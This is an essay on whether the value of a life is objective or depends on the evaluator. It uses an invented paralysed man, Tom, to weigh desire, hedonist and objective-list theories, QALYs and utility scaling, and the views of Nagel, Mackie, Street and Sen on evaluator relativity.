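# Is the value of a life objective or relative to the evaluator's own experience?

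## What it means for a life's value to depend on the evaluator

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Doctors judge welfare when they ask whether more treatment would do a patient any good, and health services do so when they decide which of two treatments to pay for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), the assumption that disabled people are badly off has played a role in the denial of life-saving treatment to disabled infants, and in the lower value that some health planners assign to disabled lives. Most of the philosophical literature asks what welfare consists in, but philosophers also disagree about whether a judgement of welfare can be true no matter who makes it, or only for judges with a certain kind of experience and a certain place in the world.

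The word "for" in the definition separates welfare from other kinds of goodness. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good whether or not it makes the giver better off. Welfare can also be negative, as it is for someone in unending agony whose life is worse for them than no life at all. Animals have welfare too, since their lives can go well or badly for them.

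### One life, three judgements

Suppose a man named Tom breaks his neck at forty and loses most of the use of his arms and legs. Ten years later, he says his life is good. A stranger who sees a friend feeding him in a restaurant thinks Tom's life must be a poor one. Tom would once have agreed with the stranger. At thirty-nine, he told his wife that such an injury would make him miserable for the rest of his life.

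Tom is invented, but real people have written about both sides of his case. Clifton (2013), a quadriplegic, thinks almost everyone has at some point glanced at a quadriplegic and muttered that the man would be better off dead. In *consent to die following sci responding to the tim bowers story* ("sci" is spinal cord injury), he describes the life as challenging and "sometimes bloody horrible", but less horrifying than it looks from outside. In *Spinal cord injury*, Sonksen and Hillier (2010), a patient and a general practitioner, describe life after the skiing accident that paralysed Sonksen, and they put his quality of life at 90% positive. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* reports a similar gap in surveys, where 18% of emergency care providers imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had one were glad to be alive.

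The three judgements of Tom's life have the same subject, the being whose life is judged, but different evaluators, the beings who judge it. When Tom at fifty judges his present life, he is both subject and evaluator. The stranger is only an evaluator. Tom at thirty-nine is harder to classify, because he is the same person as the subject but stood almost as far outside the life he was judging as the stranger does. So the familiar advice to take the subject's word for it leaves it somewhat unclear whether to believe Tom at thirty-nine or Tom at fifty.

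Holm, in *The Contested Value of Life*, draws a similar distinction between valuing a life from the first-person perspective and valuing it from the outside. An old case for the outside view comes from Herodotus, where Solon refuses to call a man fortunate until he has died. By then, setting aside an afterlife, only other people can assess his life. For the living, Holm gives priority to the person whose life it is, since that person usually knows best what their goals are and how far they have reached them. He makes an exception for someone who is steadily fulfilling a goal of genocide, because outsiders can see that such a life is not well lived. But that exception concerns the moral quality of a life. A morally appalling life might still be going very well for the man living it, so the case doesn't show that outsiders are better judges of welfare.

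### Three questions inside one word

The word "objective" can mean several things when applied to welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about theories of well-being, which count as subjective or objective depending on the sense of the terms. Someone who asks whether Tom's welfare is objective could be asking at least three questions: whether it depends on his attitudes, meaning what he likes and wants; whether the truth of a judgement about it depends on who is judging; and whether anyone can state its amount in a neutral unit.

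The standard theories of welfare address the question about attitudes. Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want, or what they would want under better conditions, such as having fuller information. Objective list theories hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Many philosophers classify hedonism and desire theories together as subjective, because on these theories something is good for a person only if they have some favourable attitude towards it or it involves such an attitude.

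Suppose a desire theory is correct, so that how well a person's life goes depends on that person's own attitudes. Tom wants to work, to see his friends and to argue about football, and he does all of these things. His life is then going well in those respects, and a stranger who denies this is wrong, just as he would be wrong to think Tom dislikes football. It is a fact that Tom wants these things, even if the stranger would hate to live like that. Welfare could therefore depend entirely on the attitudes of the person whose life it is without depending at all on who judges it.

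Something has subject-relative value when it is good or bad for a particular subject, as a hot curry may be good for Tom and bad for a man with an ulcer. Value is evaluator-relative when it varies with who is judging. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both are called "subjective". In *The Subjective Value of Life*, the philosopher Menzel uses "subjective value" to mean a life's value to the person living it, which is subject-relative.

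G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903, thought that even subject-relative value was a confused idea. If Tom says that pleasure is good for him, Moore argued, he can mean only that the pleasure he gets is good, or that his getting it is good, and "for him" adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this argument assumes its conclusion, that plain "good" is enough for every evaluative judgement we might want to make. The reply seems right, because whether it is good that Tom is happy and whether being happy is good for Tom look like different questions. Someone who thought Tom deserved to suffer could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

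Even if a life's value depends on the attitudes of the person living it, it can still depend on who is judging. A relativist can agree that Tom's desires matter but point out that someone has to decide which ones count. At thirty-nine he strongly wanted never to live as he does now, but at fifty he wants to go on. A judge who counts only present desires will rate his life highly, and a judge who gives weight to what he wanted for most of his adult years will rate it lower. If no way of counting them is correct for every judge, the verdict varies with the evaluator even though it is based entirely on Tom's own attitudes. A desire theorist who is also a realist will answer that one way is correct, and will need an argument for it.

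Menzel gives some reason to expect that argument to be hard. On his analysis, the value of a life to the person living it has one element that adds up all the stretches of the life, and another that reflects the person's interest, at a given time, in his own future. Both elements are also affected by the baseline people measure against, which varies a great deal. He concludes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to say exactly what "subjective value" refers to, although he doesn't think we can do without it. But this ambiguity doesn't show that the value of a life is relative, because each precise version of the concept could have a single right answer in Tom's case.

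The question about units also remains open. Everyone might agree that Tom's welfare depends on his desires, that his present desires are the ones that count, and that the stranger was mistaken. But a hospital choosing between a better wheelchair for Tom and a new hip for the stranger still could not tell from a complete ranking of each man's desires which of them would gain more.

### Realism, relativism and plain ignorance

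Realism about welfare is the view that some facts about how good a life is for its subject hold no matter who judges it. A realist needn't think that these facts are easy to discover, the same for everyone in the same circumstances, or expressible as a precise number. Relativism about welfare is the view that judgements of welfare are true or false only relative to an evaluator or standpoint. On that view, "Tom's life is good" might be true relative to Tom at fifty and false relative to a stranger, and neither would be mistaken.

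Most objective list theorists are probably realists, but a list that ignores the subject's attitudes is compatible with either realism or relativism. A change that the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum made to her list of human capabilities illustrates this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disability, earlier versions of the list included the use of the five senses, and she required every basic capability for a flourishing life. It followed that blind and deaf people could not flourish. From about 2000 she framed the capability more broadly, as being able to use the senses, to imagine and to think, which any combination of senses can satisfy. A realist will say that Nussbaum corrected an error, while a relativist will say that she moved from one standpoint to another and that each list was true relative to its own standpoint.

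No one disputes that evaluators know different things, and this observation is separate from either view. The stranger in the restaurant saw Tom for twenty minutes. He doesn't know about the job or the friends, and he may be imagining decades like the first terrible week in hospital. Tom at thirty-nine had never lived with paralysis. If they had the missing information, they might change their minds, which would mean the disagreement was about the facts of Tom's life.

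People can be ignorant about how their own lives compare with the alternatives, too. In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) imagines a deaf woman, Anita, who says that she is happy and values being deaf. Marsh thinks it is wise to take her word for this, because her experience is a far better guide than a stranger's intuition. But she might also say that she would have been no better off as a hearing person. If she has never heard anything, her experience alone can't establish that, since it covers only the life she has had. A hearing man who says he would have been less happy deaf has the same problem. So does Marsh, who feels sure that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota, but admits that he probably doesn't know it.

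Tom is somewhat better placed to judge than Anita, because he has lived both ways. But he speaks with more authority on "my life is good" than on "my life is as good as it would have been without the accident." A realist can accept all of this, since it concerns how well each evaluator knows the facts. To support relativism, a disagreement would have to remain once both people were well informed, and even that would not be enough, because one of them might still be wrong.

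Some limits on an evaluator come from being part of the world it models, not from missing a few facts. Such an evaluator is an embedded agent, made of the same stuff as the world and smaller than it. Every evaluator we know of is an embedded agent and faces obstacles such as having to fit a model of the world into a small part of it. This raises the question of whether any of them could judge lives from no particular standpoint.

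### Why a utility scale has no natural unit

One person's choice under risk helps show what goes wrong with units. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who must choose between two life-saving procedures. One moderately restricts limb movement. The other has a 98% chance of doing no harm and a 2% chance of causing total paralysis and severe chronic pain.

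Now put some invented numbers on the outcomes. Let life without side effects be worth 100 to this patient, life with restricted limbs 97, and life with paralysis and severe pain −50. The safer procedure has an expected value of 97. The riskier one has

0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−50) = 98 − 1 = 97,

so the two come out level. A patient who dreads the 2% may still prefer the safer procedure. In that case economists would say that −50 was the wrong number for this patient, and would lower it until the sums matched the preference. A utility function, in this sense, is a set of numbers chosen so that the option with the higher expected value is always the one the person prefers. (This works only if the person's preferences are reasonably consistent.)

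But many other sets of numbers represent the patient's preferences equally well. If we multiply each of the patient's numbers by 1.8 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the outcomes are worth 212, 206.6 and −58. The riskier procedure then has an expected value of 0.98 × 212 + 0.02 × (−58) = 206.6, so the two options are again equal in value. In general, if *u* is a utility function for someone, so is *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Here *b* sets the zero point and *a* sets the size of the unit, and the person's preferences don't determine either one.

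Changing the scale preserves the ratio between two differences in value. For this patient, the step from −50 to 97 is 49 times as large as the step from 97 to 100 on both the old scale and the new one. But the ratio between two values can change. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, because in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50. For the same reason, we can't infer from preferences alone that someone is twice as well off as before.

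The freedom to rescale is a bigger problem when we compare two people, because it can change who has priority. If the wheelchair would raise Tom's utility by 10 and the hip would raise the stranger's by 8, Tom seems to have priority. But if we double all of the stranger's numbers, his gain becomes 16 and he has priority instead. The doubled numbers describe his preferences just as well, since he still makes exactly the same choices.

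There is no agreed standard for comparing two minds. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers can be checked against each other in melting ice because they measure the same quantity. The lack of such a check for minds is a difficulty for both realists and relativists. A realist may hold that one of the two men really would gain more, but something other than their separate preferences has to show which.

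Health economists get around the problem by fixing two points on a scale. In the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a year of healthy life counts as 1 and being dead as 0, and a year in poor health falls somewhere below 1, possibly below zero. One way to place a condition on the scale is the standard gamble, which asks what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, a person would accept in exchange for living with the condition for certain. If Tom at fifty would refuse any gamble with less than a 90% chance of full health, his life scores 0.9. At thirty-nine he might have accepted a chance as low as 40%, which gives 0.4. These scores are comparable only because the scale treats a healthy year as worth the same to everyone, which is a decision about how to compare people rather than something derived from their preferences.

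The British philosopher John Harris, whose views Holm examines, rejects the QALY because it gives people's lives unequal value. He thinks everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life as much as anyone else does, whatever its quality or length. This view avoids ranking Tom below the stranger, but Holm objects that it doesn't measure how much a life is worth. It therefore can't guide a health service that must weigh saving a life against a large number of hip replacements, and whatever the service decides will put some finite value on the life it doesn't save.

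## Realist accounts of the value of a life

If a health service can put the wrong value on Tom's life, there must be some fact it has got wrong. Realists about welfare think there are such facts, but they disagree about what those facts depend on. Some say they depend on what Tom wants and enjoys. Others say they depend on whether his life contains knowledge, friendship and other things worth having, or on how his experiences feel.

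### What the subject cares about

A person's attitudes are the least mysterious place to start, because Tom's enjoyment of his work is an ordinary fact about him, like his age. Sumner (1995), in *The Subjectivity of Welfare*, argues that a theory of welfare has to start with such attitudes. In his view, a good theory should explain what makes something good for Tom, rather than just good. A subjective theorist can easily explain this by saying that it fits Tom's own concerns. An objective theorist, by definition, can't give that explanation. Sumner thinks the best alternatives, which he finds in Aristotle and Moore, both fail, and he concludes that no objective theory of welfare can be correct.

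Raibley, in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, finds a weak argument and a strong one in Sumner's work. The weak argument is that welfare must depend at least partly on what the person cares about. Raibley finds this persuasive, but a theory that lists enjoyment alongside knowledge already meets that requirement. The strong argument starts from the claim that welfare is value from a particular subject's position and concludes that it must consist largely or wholly in attitudes. Raibley objects that Sumner doesn't explain why this conclusion follows.

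The complaint goes back to *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* (1997) by Sobel, himself a subjectivist. He noticed that Sumner uses two definitions as if they were one. On the first, a theory is subjective if nothing can benefit a person unless they have a favourable attitude towards it. On the second, a theory is subjective if attitudes make any difference at all. Suppose a theorist holds that the best flavour of ice cream for you is the one you prefer, but that a seriously unequal relationship is bad for you whether or not you mind it. This theory is objective on the first definition and subjective on the second. Its defender can explain much of the "for" in "good for" just as Sumner recommends.

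Sobel thinks an objectivist could even explain what makes a person's welfare theirs without mentioning attitudes. Perfectionists hold that a being's welfare lies in how well it develops the excellences of its own nature, so they can say that Tom's welfare is his because the nature he is perfecting is his. Sumner objects that someone at the end of their life could sensibly wonder whether they would have been better off caring less about perfection. Sobel replies that they could also wonder whether they would have been better off pandering less to their own attitudes. Being able to wonder whether a claim is true doesn't show that it's false, since people can also wonder whether water is H2O.

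Sobel seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Calling something good for a person implies some link between them, and an attitude is only one possible link. But this doesn't make perfectionism true. Sobel compares it with the silly theory that things are good for you to the extent that they are green, and he has some sympathy with people who find perfectionism almost as odd.

Subjectivists have their own problem with preferences. Suppose that one option can be better for a person than another only if the person prefers it. Sobel imagines preferring, on moral grounds, the preservation of ten thousand acres of rain forest to an important promotion. The rule implies that the promotion can't be better for him than the survival of the forest, but it obviously could be. Similarly, if Tom gave up a better wheelchair so that his wife could stop working nights, we could infer that he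 loves her but not that he was better off without the wheelchair. A subjectivist therefore has to separate the preferences that bear on a person's welfare from the rest, and Sobel thinks nobody has found a convincing way to do it.

None of these disputes gives the evaluator any say, which is easier to see if we write the theories as a formula. Let *A* stand for Tom's attitudes and *L* for everything else that happens in his life. His welfare is then

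*W* = *f*(*A*, *L*).

A desire theorist thinks *f* measures how far *L* satisfies the desires in *A*. A perfectionist thinks *f* either ignores *A* or treats it as one more human capacity that can develop well or badly. They disagree about *f*, but neither includes the attitudes of a stranger evaluating the life. A relativist needs a third term, *E*, for the evaluator.

Dale Dorsey's judgement subjectivism, which Raibley mentions, gives weight to an evaluator's judgement only when the evaluator is also the subject. On this theory, something is good for a person only if that person believes it is good. If Tom at fifty judges that his friendships are good for him, his judgement helps to make it so. If the stranger judges that the friendships are worthless to Tom, the theory gives that judgement no weight.

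### Knowledge, friendship and people who don't care

Raibley's examples of objective goods include knowledge, love, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty, sensory awareness and mobility. If mobility belongs on the list, Tom has been worse off in one respect since his accident, and he is mistaken if he denies it. This gives the stranger in the restaurant only limited support, because a life that lacks one good can contain plenty of others. Tom's life could still be good, as he says it is, even if he is wrong about mobility.

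Most of the case for objective goods rests on examples of people who get what they want and still seem badly off. Heathwood (2014) collects several in *Subjective theories of well-being*. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Moore compared a drunkard happily smashing crockery with a man who fully appreciates *King Lear*. Thomas Nagel described an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him in the state of a contented infant, with a custodian who satisfies all his remaining desires. The injured man doesn't mind his condition, but most people would pity him, for his own sake as well as his family's.

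Rawls himself accepted that the grass-counter's life could be a good one for the grass-counter. Some of the resistance to this probably comes from imagining how bored we would be, which is the same mistake people make when they see Tom's wheelchair and imagine their own despair. The man with the brain injury is harder for a subjectivist to explain. The subjectivist could say that the injury frustrated his earlier desires, but would then have to explain why desires nobody has any longer should still count.

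Moore thought that "for" adds nothing to "good". In "Hedonism", the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says that goodness can't belong to one person, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. If it is good that I have something, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do. He thought this refuted egoism, the view that each person's own happiness is the only good, because it is a contradiction to say that my happiness and yours are each the only good thing.

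Moore's argument would make the value of a life independent of the evaluator, but it would also eliminate welfare, the idea that a life can be good for the person living it. We could ask only how much good Tom's life contains, as we might ask how much beauty a museum contains. The egoist can also avoid the contradiction. Many women can each be somebody's only mother, because "mother" expresses a relation between two people. If "good for" also expresses a relation, each person's happiness can be the only thing good for that person. Moore needs to show that "good for" can't work like this, and his observation that goodness isn't a possession doesn't show it.

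Objectivists who hold that some things are good for a person whatever that person's attitudes have to answer Heathwood's example of Henry. Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is a basic good, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He doesn't care about any of it, he never will, and it has no use in his life. *Welfare* (Heathwood 2010) gives the example of a carpenter who likes his job and his softball and finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow. It is hard to believe that studying organic chemistry for its own sake would make his life any better for him. People who loved him wouldn't push him to do it, and Heathwood adds that no one rewards a person with something that person doesn't care about at all.

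Peter Railton expressed the principle behind these cases when he wrote that a good that could never engage the person would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". He meant what would engage the person if they were rational and aware, which raises problems of its own. Heathwood and Raibley both see a risk that the principle merely restates subjectivism. The examples are better evidence than the principle, and Henry's seems to show that knowledge doesn't automatically benefit people. It would be harder to construct the same example with friendship, because a man can hardly have friends without caring about them.

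Hybrid theories accommodate both sets of cases. Raibley describes Robert Adams's view that welfare consists in enjoying things that are objectively excellent. On this view, Henry gets no welfare from his insects because he doesn't enjoy them, and the grass-counter gets little from his lawns because counting grass isn't excellent. This looks like a good compromise, but a realist version needs a fact about which things are excellent, and the usual objections to objective goods apply to that fact too.

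Even if such facts exist, they might not determine how good a whole life is. Heathwood asks how the knowledge someone gains from a newspaper article compares with the freedom they gain each day when the speed limit goes up. Some philosophers doubt that such questions have true answers. If they are right, it could be a fact that friendship and mobility are both good for Tom, even if there is no fact about whether the friends he has made since the accident are worth more to him than the use of his legs. One could then be a realist about the value of particular goods in a life without being a realist about how good the life is overall.

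### Pain as a value known by having it

Hedonists have less trouble with weights, because they count only one kind of thing. But they still face Henry's problem, as Heathwood argues with the example of a climber who has little interest in pleasure and would gladly give it up to climb all the tallest mountains in the world. Her life seems to go well if she reaches the summits, even if she is cold and miserable on the way. But people are seldom indifferent to severe pain, and some hedonists think we can learn something about value in general from this.

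Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, asks two questions that she thinks other realists have left unanswered: what makes the concept of goodness apply objectively to anything in the world, and how could we know what it applies to? She answers that goodness and badness are qualia, or felt qualities of experience. Grief and toothache differ in many ways, but she thinks they share a quality that we can describe accurately only as badness. She argues that we get the concept of badness from feeling it, so it is a conceptual truth that an experience with this quality is bad in itself. Hewitt has since defended the view as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette.

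Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking which ways of forming beliefs we should trust. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process has produced are true, then a belief has a 95.4% chance of being true if all we know about it is that it came from this process. Introspection, meaning attention to what an experience is like, has a good record on nonmoral matters, such as whether an experience of sound has volume. It also produces the belief that pleasure is good. The other processes behind our moral beliefs have a terrible record, because people disagree so widely that many of them must be wrong. Sinhababu's main example is genocide, which many societies have thought right and proudly carried out. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

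Put together, with pain in the place of pleasure, this reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person in pain can tell, by attending to it, what the pain is like.
2. Part of what it is like is that it is bad.
3. It has this quality whatever anyone believes about it.
4. Other people's pains have the same quality.
5. So anyone's pain is bad, whoever judges it.
6. So everyone has some reason to want anyone's pain to stop.

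Step 2 can mean that pain hurts in a way we can't help hating, which few people would deny. It can also mean that there is reason to get rid of pain, but it is less clear that we learn this just by attending to it. Moore's followers would say that we can always ask whether a pleasant experience is good, and that the question wouldn't make sense if "good" and "pleasant" meant the same thing. Hewitt answers that people who ask this are usually asking whether the pleasure is good all things considered, including its effects. That explains many doubts about pleasure, such as doubts about a fifth glass of wine, but it doesn't clearly explain all of them.

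The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the appeal to direct access is a bad argument. He begins with people who think the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself. Their view does seem to have a problem, because feeling the pleasure would not be the same as feeling its value. Hewitt avoids this problem by saying that the badness of a bad feeling is the feeling itself. But then we have to accept that the two are identical before we can learn anything about value from introspection.

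For step 4, Sinhababu again compares pleasure with sound. If my experiences of sound have volume, I should expect yours to have volume too. Likewise, if attending to my pleasure shows that it is good, I should expect your pleasure to be good. This inference is reasonable for creatures as alike as two people, but we can't use it to work out how much your pain hurts. Sinhababu also allows that it may be hard to find out whether some animals feel pleasure at all.

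Step 5 has two readings, and a realist about welfare needs only the more modest one. Suppose Tom has a burning pain in his shoulder. On the modest reading, his life is going worse *for him* while the pain lasts, and this is true whether Tom says it, or his doctor, or a sadist. The sadist can admit this without caring about it, and his enjoyment of Tom's pain probably depends on its being true. On the more ambitious reading, which utilitarians need, Tom's pain also makes the world worse, and the sadist has a reason to want it to stop. People usually object that this kind of argument slides from "bad for me" to "bad", but the modest reading doesn't make that move.

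Step 6 needs the claim that my pain gives you a reason to act, and introspection can't establish that claim because, by Sinhababu's own account, it yields beliefs only about experience. Hewitt argues that it would be arbitrary to count the badness of some experiences and ignore the rest. An egoist will reply that it isn't arbitrary to give special attention to the pains one will feel oneself.

### The man in the next bed

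Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, defends something like step 6 without being a hedonist. He treats objectivity as a way of understanding things. We step back from our view of something, form a new view that includes the old one and our place in the world, and see how much of the old view survives. He thinks that when we do this with reasons, the least plausible result is that none survive. He challenges anyone who believes it to look at a person with a hand near a hot stove and deny that this person has any reason to keep the hand away.

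But people's reasons to avoid pain might still hold in two forms. A reason is agent-relative if its general form refers to the person who has it, as when everyone has a reason to pursue their own interests. If something is good for Jones and bad for Smith, Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has the same kind of reason to want it not to happen. A reason is agent-neutral if its general form doesn't refer to the person who has it, as when anyone has a reason to want less misery in the world. Nagel counts both as objective because an outsider can understand both. That fits the modest reading of step 5, because someone who thinks pain gives a reason only to the sufferer can still be a realist about the sufferer's welfare.

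Nagel thinks pain gives everyone a reason to want it relieved. If its badness were purely agent-relative, giving a reason only to the person in pain, someone with a headache would have a reason to take an aspirin, but there would be no impersonal reason for that person to have one. Nagel finds this very peculiar. He then imagines people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One patient understands why each person's pain gives that person a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how his neighbour's groaning could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own and that gives the patient a reason to want it relieved.

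Nagel admits to being handicapped by finding his conclusion self-evident, since he has nothing more certain to argue from. He argues instead about where the burden of proof lies. Wanting pain to stop isn't a personal project like wanting to write a novel. People want this without training or choice, and they want it because the pain is bad, so the badness doesn't come from their deciding to want the pain gone. He therefore thinks that anyone who says burns matter only to their victims has to show why. This will persuade most people who have been in a hospital ward, though not a consistent egoist, whom Nagel considers unreasonable but not guilty of a contradiction.

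The case also covers only part of a life. Nagel chose pain and simple physical pleasure because they don't depend on activities or desires that need justifying. He is more cautious about preferences and projects, which include most of what Tom values, such as his work and his arguments about football.

### Are such facts too strange to exist?

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie denied that values are part of the fabric of the world. Nagel quotes him as writing that if they were, they would have to be "entities or qualities or relations of ...". They would be strange because an objective value would somehow require us to care about it, whereas we are free to care or not about an ordinary fact, such as the height of a table. Philosophers call this the argument from queerness.

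The desire theory is the least vulnerable to Mackie's objection that objective values would be strange. Tom wants to see his friends and does see them, and nothing about that is strange. But if a desire theorist adds that this is *good* for Tom, and that anyone who denies it is mistaken, Mackie can ask what further fact this claim describes.

Nagel replies that Mackie misunderstands what realists believe in. On his view, the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can look at the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not a mysterious extra property of pains. In discussion, Mackie objected that his argument applied directly to reasons, because we don't need them to explain anything that happens. Nagel answered that this begs the question, since claims about reasons were never meant to explain events. Either seems unlikely to persuade the other, because they disagree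 about what would count as grounds for believing in a value.

Hedonic realists try to pass Mackie's test instead of rejecting it. Tom's pain explains why he takes a tablet. If the badness of the pain is simply how it feels, then the badness explains it too, and is no stranger than pain itself. It is harder to show that Tom's pain gives other people a reason to act. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, suggests doing without such a reason. He thinks there are moral facts about what is good and bad, but that these facts aren't about reasons or obligations, and so don't involve the demands that Mackie found strange. If so, a nurse could recognise that Tom's pain is bad without this fact alone giving her a reason to bring the tablet. Nagel couldn't accept that, because he thinks the badness consists in the reason. Giving up the reason matters less to a realist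 about welfare, whose question was only how well things were going for Tom.

### Evolution and the belief that pain is bad

Natural selection favoured animals that cared for their young and kept away from fire, and it has influenced our own values. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street asked realists how this process is related to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, we would need extraordinary luck for evolution to have given us true beliefs about value. A realist could say instead that our ancestors survived because they grasped truths about value. But a simpler explanation is that parents who value their children tend to raise them, whether or not the children are objectively valuable.

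Sinhababu also uses this kind of argument. He agrees that evolution made us fairly good at finding food, because an animal with false beliefs about food will starve, and that no similar pressure favoured true moral beliefs. But he exempts the belief that pleasure is good, because it comes from introspection, which has proved reliable elsewhere. Similarly, he says, Galileo could trust his telescope when he saw moons around Jupiter because it had shown distant things on earth accurately. Ravneberg (2015) makes the related suggestion that if painfulness and pleasurableness are themselves moral facts, we can expect our moral intuitions to be roughly correct in some situations, though not in all.

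The exemption is doubtful. The belief that pain is bad may be the easiest of our beliefs about value to explain by natural selection, since an animal that takes its pain to be bad will pull its foot out of a fire. Nobody can check whether pleasure is good, either, in the way that astronomers could check Galileo's moons with better telescopes. A hedonic realist can answer that we couldn't have evolved to be wrong about this, because feeling bad and being bad are the same thing. But this answer relies on Hewitt's identity claim, and someone who already accepts that claim doesn't need the comparison with Galileo.

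Street, who advised Hewitt's dissertation along with Nagel, by contrast thinks of pain as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make it stop, so that its badness depends on the creature's taking it that way. Some patients on morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Their reports fit both Street's account, on which they have lost an attitude towards the sensation, and Hewitt's, on which they have lost the felt badness that used to come with it.

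Either way, how bad the pain is depends on something about the patient, and a visitor at the bedside can be wrong about it. Street's wider view, constructivism, does make an evaluator's reasons depend on the evaluator's own attitudes, but her account of pain alone doesn't imply this. Her evolutionary argument challenges the claim that what Tom hates is bad for him no matter who is judging, but not the fact that he hates it.

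### If there is nothing that pain is like

Hedonic realists rely on pain having a felt quality, which illusionists about consciousness deny. Illusionists think that phenomenal consciousness, the "what it is like" of an experience, only seems to exist when we introspect. The philosopher François Kammerer argues that this puts the badness of pain in doubt. People say pain is bad because of how it feels. If nothing feels like anything in the sense they mean, they are mistaken, and the illusionist has to find another reason why pain is bad or accept that it matters less than we thought. The objection also weakens steps 1 and 2 of the hedonic argument together, because we judge that pain is bad through the same introspection that, if illusionists are right, misleads us about what pain is.

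Sinhababu thinks that distrusting introspection on this point is a bizarre sort of scepticism about one's own experience. It does sound bizarre, but an illusionist will say that a good enough illusion would leave us just as certain. A safer reply returns to the subject's attitudes. Illusionists don't deny that people in pain groan, plead for morphine and would give up a great deal to make it stop. Heathwood mentions a theory on which an experience is painful, roughly, when the person having it wants it not to be happening. If that is right, pain can be bad for someone because it frustrates a strong desire, whether or not illusionism is true. But the argument then no longer rests on a felt quality of badness, and some people will doubt that frustrating a creature's desire matters if the creature feels nothing.

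Unlike the illusionists, Nagel holds that how things appear is part of what exists. He says physicists made progress by leaving out how things look, smell and feel to creatures like us, and this worked so well that philosophers have tried to explain the mind in the same way. In his view, we can form a general idea of points of view that aren't ours, and so understand that a cockroach may taste its food. But even with a complete objective theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, we wouldn't know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. Nagel concludes that some of reality can be understood only from a particular point of view.

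Nagel says the same about value. He thinks some values can't be understood neutrally, and some can't be understood even with sympathy. He doesn't think people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping are irrational, but he thinks their reasons make sense only within a system of values that is completely alien to him, and that he hopes will stay that way. Parts of Tom's life may be just as alien to the stranger in the restaurant. A realist can say that those parts are good for Tom and that the stranger isn't equipped to see it. Nagel makes the slightly weaker claim that a correct objective view would have to leave room for the runners' reasons without endorsing them. A relativist will ask in what sense running is then good for the runners no matter who judges, if the most objective judge we can imagine neither affirms nor denies that it is.

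## Relativist accounts of the value of a life

The stranger in the restaurant knew almost nothing about Tom, so his verdict counted for little. Suppose the stranger, Alan, becomes Tom's carer. After a year he knows about the work, the friends, the burning shoulder and the arguments about football, and he can see that Tom enjoys himself. He still thinks a life in which a man can't wash or feed himself isn't worth living for that man. Tom thinks his life is well worth living, because he has a job he cares about and people he loves.

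Most realists will say that one of them is wrong. Philosophers have found several ways to resist this conclusion, which are easily confused because most are called relativism. On some of these views, only the importance of Tom's life depends on who is judging it. On others, the truth about his welfare does too, which is a much stronger claim.

### A mother and a stranger

In 1982 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen suggested that the goodness of an outcome might depend on the position of the person evaluating it, which he called evaluator relativity. The classical utilitarians had assumed that an outcome has the same value from every evaluator's position, and Sen explored what follows if it does not. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, credits Sen with bringing evaluator relativity into consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on how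 good its results are.

Suppose a pain clinic has one free hour. It can spend the hour on Tom's shoulder, or half an hour each on two other patients who are in just as much pain. Treatment would raise the welfare of any of the three by 10, assuming that different people's welfare can be measured in the same units. A stranger counts everyone's welfare once, while Tom's mother counts her son's three times.

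| Evaluator | *V* if the clinic treats Tom | *V* if it treats the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's mother | 3 × 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| A stranger | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The two rankings are opposite, yet both can seem correct. Hammerton describes a similar case, in which a father has only enough antivenom to save either his daughter or two children he doesn't know. Many people judge that he ought to save his daughter.

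Neither ranking is just a matter of taste. The woman is in fact Tom's mother, and if that makes it correct to give him extra weight, her ranking is correct whatever her mood. If she had quarrelled with Tom and counted him at half, her ranking would have been wrong. The stranger could also work out which ranking is correct for the mother. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen argued that a valuation can depend on the evaluator's position without depending on who the evaluator is, and so can still be objective. He had earlier compared this with looking at Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east.

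Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, accepts Sen's point about the mountain but rejects the comparison. Different light reaches the eye on the two sides of Everest, which explains why the two judgements differ. But suppose a boy breaks his leg. His father calls it terrible, and a neighbour calls it a shame but not that bad. Both are judging the same broken leg under different descriptions, and Regan finds nothing comparable to the difference in light to explain how both could be right. The closest he can come is that the father ought to care more about the leg than the neighbour does.

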